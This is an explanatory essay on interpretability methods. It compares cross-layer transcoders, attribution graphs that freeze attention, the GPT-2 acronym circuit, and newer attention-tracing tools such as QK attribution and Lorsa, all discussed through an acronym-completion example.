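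*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), by Shabalin and Piotrowski, applies a similar measure to real language models. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely match a single neuron, and the remaining features alone reached about 0.05. In two open CLTs, features that relied more on cross-layer decoders tended to match neurons less well, which Shabalin and Piotrowski take as preliminary evidence that cross-layer connections are unfaithful. They didn't test interventions. A low score is also hard to interpret, because Olah expects even a good transcoder to match the Jacobian imperfectly when a model stores many features in the same neurons.

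Researchers can also test the method on a mechanism they already understand. The interpretability company Goodfire, in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, trained a CLT on GPT-2 Small and gave the model the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found neurons that favor years later than the starting year, whatever that year is. The CLT produced relevant features, but several did not do this for every starting year. One promoted 62 as the end year even when the war began in 1790. Another worked only for starting years between 6 and 14. Goodfire thinks the results support using CLTs as a discovery tool but hint that CLTs divide up the mechanism differently from the model. The "say" features for "DAG" could be similarly narrow, since Ameisen and colleagues also selected them from the graph of a single prompt.

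Newer designs have improved coverage more clearly than faithfulness. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each token a fixed number of active features and lets training distribute them across layers. The table compares the paper's CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base with one that uses JumpReLU, the activation function in the CLT for 18L.

| | JumpReLU | Cross-Layer TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Active features per token, all layers | 452 | 360 |
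| Reconstruction error | 32.17% | 27.07% |
| Replacement score | 0.589 | 0.617 |
| Completeness | 0.897 | 0.902 |

The new CLT therefore explains slightly more of each graph with a fifth fewer features. Zhuo and colleagues report no intervention tests, so it's unknown whether the new CLT's steps are closer to the model's own. The new CLT still gives some early layers more features than their difficulty would suggest, which Zhuo and colleagues connect to the low training penalty on decoders that Lange and colleagues describe.

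Lange and colleagues would prefer to fix this by penalizing each layer's decoder separately, but they hadn't yet tested the idea. A reader who had tried it on Qwen 3 replied to their online post, reporting little change in how active features were spread across layers.

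## Attention, which the graph leaves out, and an earlier study of acronyms in GPT-2

A CLT's possible shortcuts all concern MLPs. Attention heads appear in the NDAG graph only as fixed weights inside its edges. The graph therefore shows that information about "Digital" reaches the last position, but not why the heads there read from "Digital" or how the D ends up first.

### What freezing attention hides

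A head decides where to read by scoring pairs of positions. Leaving out a scaling constant, the score for reading from position *j* while at position *i* is

$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$$

where $W_{QK}$ is the matrix of the head's QK circuit. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Anything that changes either vector can redirect the head, including a word that the head never reads from. The local replacement model treats the finished weights as constants, so these influences have no edges.

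The invented edge from the first section shows how large an effect the graph could miss. A "Digital" feature with an activation of 4 passed through an attention weight of 0.8 and an OV match of 0.625, giving an edge of 2. Suppose the head gives "Digital" a weight of 0.8 only because "National" comes before it, and would otherwise give it 0.2. Without "National", the edge would be 4 × 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.5, and the total input to "say D_" would fall from 3 to 1.5. Half of the input would depend on "National" through attention, but the graph would not show that dependence.

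Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" works this way, which would explain its weak edges in the graph. A simpler explanation is that the prompt already contains the N, so 18L doesn't need the word to complete the acronym.

The interventions couldn't distinguish between these explanations because they also kept attention frozen. Ameisen and colleagues don't report a proper test, which would suppress the "National" features, let 18L recompute its attention, and check whether the weight on "Digital" falls.

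Freezing attention may also have made the reported suppressions look stronger than they would be in a model running freely. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later altered what certain heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attend to. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when an earlier one stops attending. If 18L has similar backups, freezing attention would have kept them from compensating in the acronym tests.

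It is also unclear how the model orders the letters. 18L might use different heads for different positions in the acronym, with one reading from the word after "National" and writing "D in first place", and another reading from the word after that. The ordering would then happen in QK circuits, which the graph can't show. Alternatively, an early layer might mark "Digital" as the second word of the name, and the heads would copy the mark along with the word. Such a mark could appear in the graph as a feature. The published diagram has no such feature, which slightly favors the first explanation, but it leaves out much of the graph.

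### Whether attention is the crux

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but say they chose case studies in which attention is not the "crux" of the computation. They give two examples where it is. One is induction, in which a model repeats a pattern from earlier in the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally", but not to the fact that "Aunt" came before it. The other is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model identified B as correct.

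The defense fits one part of the acronym task well, because 18L has to combine three letters into one token and the graph shows that step in detail. But finding the right words resembles induction. In the "Aunt" example, the model matches the current word to an earlier one and reads what came next. In the acronym, it could match the current "n" to the initial of "National" and read the words that follow. If 18L works this way, attention is central to choosing and ordering the letters, and the graph explains only what happens afterwards.

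### Acronyms in GPT-2 Small

A year before the NDAG study, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo at the University of Alicante examined attention in a similar task. For *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, they made up 800 names, such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper", and had GPT-2 Small write each three-letter acronym. They drew the nouns at random so that the model couldn't have memorized the answers. They also chose words that GPT-2's tokenizer splits after the first letter ("Cane" becomes "C" and "ane") and acronyms that it splits into single letters.

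They measured the logit difference, which is the score of the correct letter minus that of the highest-scoring wrong capital. It averaged 2.22, which corresponds to the correct letter being about nine times as likely as that wrong one.

To find the responsible components, García-Carrasco and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one, then repeated the normal run with one component's output replaced by its output from the corrupted run. If the logit difference fell, the component was carrying information that the corruption changed. They used three kinds of corruption, which the table shows for the prompt "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", where the next letter should be L.

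| Corruption | Change to the prompt |
|---|---|
| Current word | "Lender" becomes "Tandem" |
| Previous words | "Cane" and "Knee" become "Ego" and "Icy" |
| Previous letters | "CK" becomes "BJ" |

Changing the current word revealed four important heads: 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head. García-Carrasco and colleagues call them letter movers because, while GPT-2 is predicting a letter, they attend mostly to the capital at the start of the corresponding word and copy it. The weights support this reading, since the output favored the same letter when the researchers passed each capital through the OV circuits of all four heads together. The pattern was faint for head 8.11 by itself.

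Changing the previous letters also hurt the prediction considerably, because the letter movers use the last letter written to find the next word. Changing the previous words had a smaller effect and revealed a second route to the same information. Heads 1.0, 2.2 and 4.11 pass information from each word's capital to the next word's capital, and head 5.8, with help from two of the letter movers, carries it on to the acronym. These eight of the model's 144 heads form the circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes the circuit as one of its tasks and labels head 5.8 an "information bridge".

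When GPT-2 predicts the first letter, it has no previous letter to go by, so it needs other information about which word comes first. García-Carrasco and colleagues tested two possible sources. One is the positional embedding, a vector that GPT-2 adds to each token to encode its place in the text. Swapping these vectors between the first and third words' capitals barely changed where head 8.11 attended. The other is how much each token attends to the marker at the start of the text. Later tokens generally attend to it less, so the amount indicates roughly how far along a token is. Swapping these amounts between the same two capitals did change where the head attended, mainly for the first letter.

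As a final check, they replaced every head's output with its average over the dataset and then restored the circuit's heads one at a time. Restoring head 8.11 alone raised the logit difference for the third letter from about −1 to 2. Restoring all eight heads brought performance back to that of the full model.

Patching MLPs had no relevant effect. García-Carrasco and colleagues expected this because the task mostly requires moving information between positions. But an acronym is still the right completion for every corrupted prompt, and the measure compares only capital letters. If an MLP detected that an acronym belongs here, its output would be much the same in both runs, and patching it would change little. The experiment therefore provides no evidence for or against the "in an acronym" features that Ameisen and colleagues found in 18L.

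### Why the two accounts differ

In GPT-2, acronym completion appears to depend almost entirely on a few attention heads. In the 18L graph, features that replace the MLPs combine the letters instead. Several differences between the studies could explain this contrast.

| | GPT-2 study | NDAG study |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 12 | 18 |
| Evidence | 800 invented names | One invented name |
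| Initials in the prompt | Separate tokens | Parts of whole-word tokens |
| Answer | One letter per token | Three letters in one token |
| Units | Heads and whole MLPs | CLT features |
| Attention patterns | Measured and altered | Fixed |

The most natural explanation is that the tasks differ. GPT-2 only had to copy a capital letter that was already its own token, while 18L had to get the letter D from "Digital" and then find a single token with the right letter in each of three places. MLPs are well suited to combining information in this way because they are nonlinear.

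They may not be strictly necessary, however. Suppose heads alone added 1 unit to a token's logit for having D as its first letter, 1 for A as its second and 1 for G as its third. "Dag" would gain 3 units and "dog" 2, making "dag" only about 2.7 times as likely as "dog". To reach 18L's confidence of 99.2%, the heads would have to write much stronger signals, or the MLPs would have to widen the gap.

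The methods also have opposite biases. The CLT replaces only MLPs, so every intermediate step in an attribution graph is an MLP feature, however much the attention heads contribute. Patching one MLP at a time can understate the MLPs' role, because if several contribute the same information, swapping the output of one leaves the others intact and may have little effect.

The models may also have learned different procedures, since they differ in depth and tokenizer. Because the two studies differ in task, model and method, comparing them doesn't show which differences produced the contrast. Running both methods on one model would help isolate the effect of the method. CLTs for GPT-2 already exist, so a researcher could graph "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (WV" and see whether "say Z" features appear between the word and the answer. If they did, at least part of the contrast would come from the method.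 A researcher could also patch 18L's heads and MLPs on many names like the National Digital Analytics Group.

### What GPT-2 suggests about "National"

The GPT-2 results make the "National" hypothesis plausible. A word that the model has already abbreviated still affects the next letter, apparently by helping the letter movers attend to the next word. An attribution graph with frozen attention would not show this effect. If 18L has similar heads, "National" could mark "Digital" as the word that follows it, and the heads at the last position could use this mark to attend to "Digital".

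But the same results give a reason to doubt that "National" matters much. In GPT-2, the previous letter influenced the prediction more than the previous words did, and García-Carrasco and colleagues note that it supplies the same information more easily. The NDAG prompt contains that letter, so by analogy the final "n" would have most of the influence on 18L's completion, and "National" would be a weaker source of the same information.

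The analogy is also loose because GPT-2 has to find only one word at a time, while 18L needs three words at once and must keep them in order. A cue for the next word would help 18L find "Digital" but wouldn't be enough to find "Analytics" or "Group". I expect 18L to depend more on position than GPT-2 does for its second and third letters, but no published experiment on 18L tests this.

### Tracing why heads attend

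Kamath and colleagues published the most direct extension of attribution graphs on July 31, 2025. Their method, QK attribution, splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features. If the vector at each position is a sum of feature directions $v$ with activations $a$, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{f}\sum_{g} a_f\, a_g \left(v_f^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_g\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

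Here *f* runs over features at the reading position and *g* over features at the position the head might read from. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a feature for "N at the start of an acronym" has an activation of 2 at the last position, and a feature for "word after 'National'" has an activation of 1 on "Digital". If the term in parentheses is 1.5, the pair adds 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3 to the score. After the softmax, this multiplies the weight on "Digital" by $e^3$, or about 20, relative to the other positions. Finding such a pair in 18L would be direct evidence for the "National" hypothesis.

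A second quantity, the head loading, measures how much each head contributes to an edge. It is hard to compute in a CLT graph because the number of chains of heads an edge can pass through grows exponentially with the distance between layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore switched to sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that an edge crosses only one layer of heads. This makes effects through MLPs nonlinear, so those parts of the graph are more specific to the prompt and possibly harder to interpret. Explaining attention in the NDAG example would require building a new graph rather than just adding labels to the existing one.

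The method supplied the explanations missing from both of the earlier failures. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads matched features for names of aunts and uncles at the two positions. When Kamath and colleagues removed these features from the "Sally" side of the heads' QK circuits, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead. In the multiple-choice question, heads attended to positions with features that mark a correct answer.

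None of their case studies involves an acronym, and two of the method's limitations would matter if it were applied to one. The method explains individual attention scores, but it doesn't automatically explain why one position received more weight than the others after the softmax. It also leaves out positional information, which probably helps a model keep the letters in order.

### Replacing the heads

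QK attributions still treat the model's original heads as units. This is a problem if one head does several jobs, or if several heads share one job, which researchers call attention superposition. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes Anthropic's attempt to train a wider attention layer that would imitate the original with simpler heads. Some of its heads were interpretable, but the team couldn't solve problems with the training, so they tried narrower experiments.

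One of these was the multi-token transcoder, whose features move information using mixtures of the original heads' attention patterns. In an 18-layer model, when each feature was restricted to a single head, two to four times as many features had to be active to reach the same accuracy. Jermyn and colleagues take this as evidence of attention superposition. But these transcoders reuse the model's own attention patterns, so they can't explain why a head attends to one word rather than another.

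Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, does learn new attention patterns. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained it to reproduce each attention layer's output with thousands of small heads. Each head writes in a single direction, and only a few are active on any token. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, about 6,000 of them replaced the 12 heads in each layer. Roughly half of the new heads came mainly from one original head, and the rest combined two or more.

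Lorsa is the only method here with a published result on abbreviations. He and colleagues show an "Acronym Head" in layer 5 that attends to the parentheses and the preceding text to predict an abbreviation. They also list three heads in layer 6 for abbreviations in parentheses. These examples suggest that models other than GPT-2 also have recognizable acronym-related attention. But they are illustrations from a catalog, and the researchers don't trace how the heads choose letters or put them in order. Their early attempts to find heads whose output affects where later heads attend also failed, and "National" would need to act through such a connection.

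In April 2026 Neuronpedia added graphs that combine Lorsa heads with MLP transcoders for the open model Qwen3-1.7B. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) explain in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that the graphs also list the pairs of features that contribute to each Lorsa head's attention. Their example is the question about Dallas, but anyone can now enter an acronym.

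A different approach is to simplify a model's attention before tracing the model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 further until it used only 0.22% of its attention connections, with almost no loss in prediction accuracy. Fewer heads then contribute to each edge of a CLT graph, so it's easier to tell which ones matter. But the graph describes the retrained model, which may not solve a task in the same way as the original.

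### What a single head does elsewhere

HeadVis, which Anthropic released in May 2026, is a tool for examining one attention head across many examples of ordinary text. It shows where the head attends and which features account for it. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) studied four kinds of head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, none of them involved in acronyms. One was a head that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. It also had two unrelated jobs, joining the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year such as 1776. Even "years" was too broad a label, because the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

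Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behavior on a narrow task rarely matches its behavior on text in general. This applies to the letter movers, which García-Carrasco and colleagues identified using only acronym prompts. Head 8.11 may well copy capitals in many other settings, or do something else. It would still have its role in the acronym circuit, but "letter mover" might describe only a small part of what it does.

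The letter movers would also be difficult for Lorsa. Luger and colleagues point out that methods whose units each write in one direction tend to split general copying across many units. A head that can copy any capital might become a separate unit for every letter, much as the CLT represented "say D_" with six features. Luger and colleagues see no good way yet to break an attention layer into simple parts, and they suggest testing the existing methods on a few early heads that people already understand.
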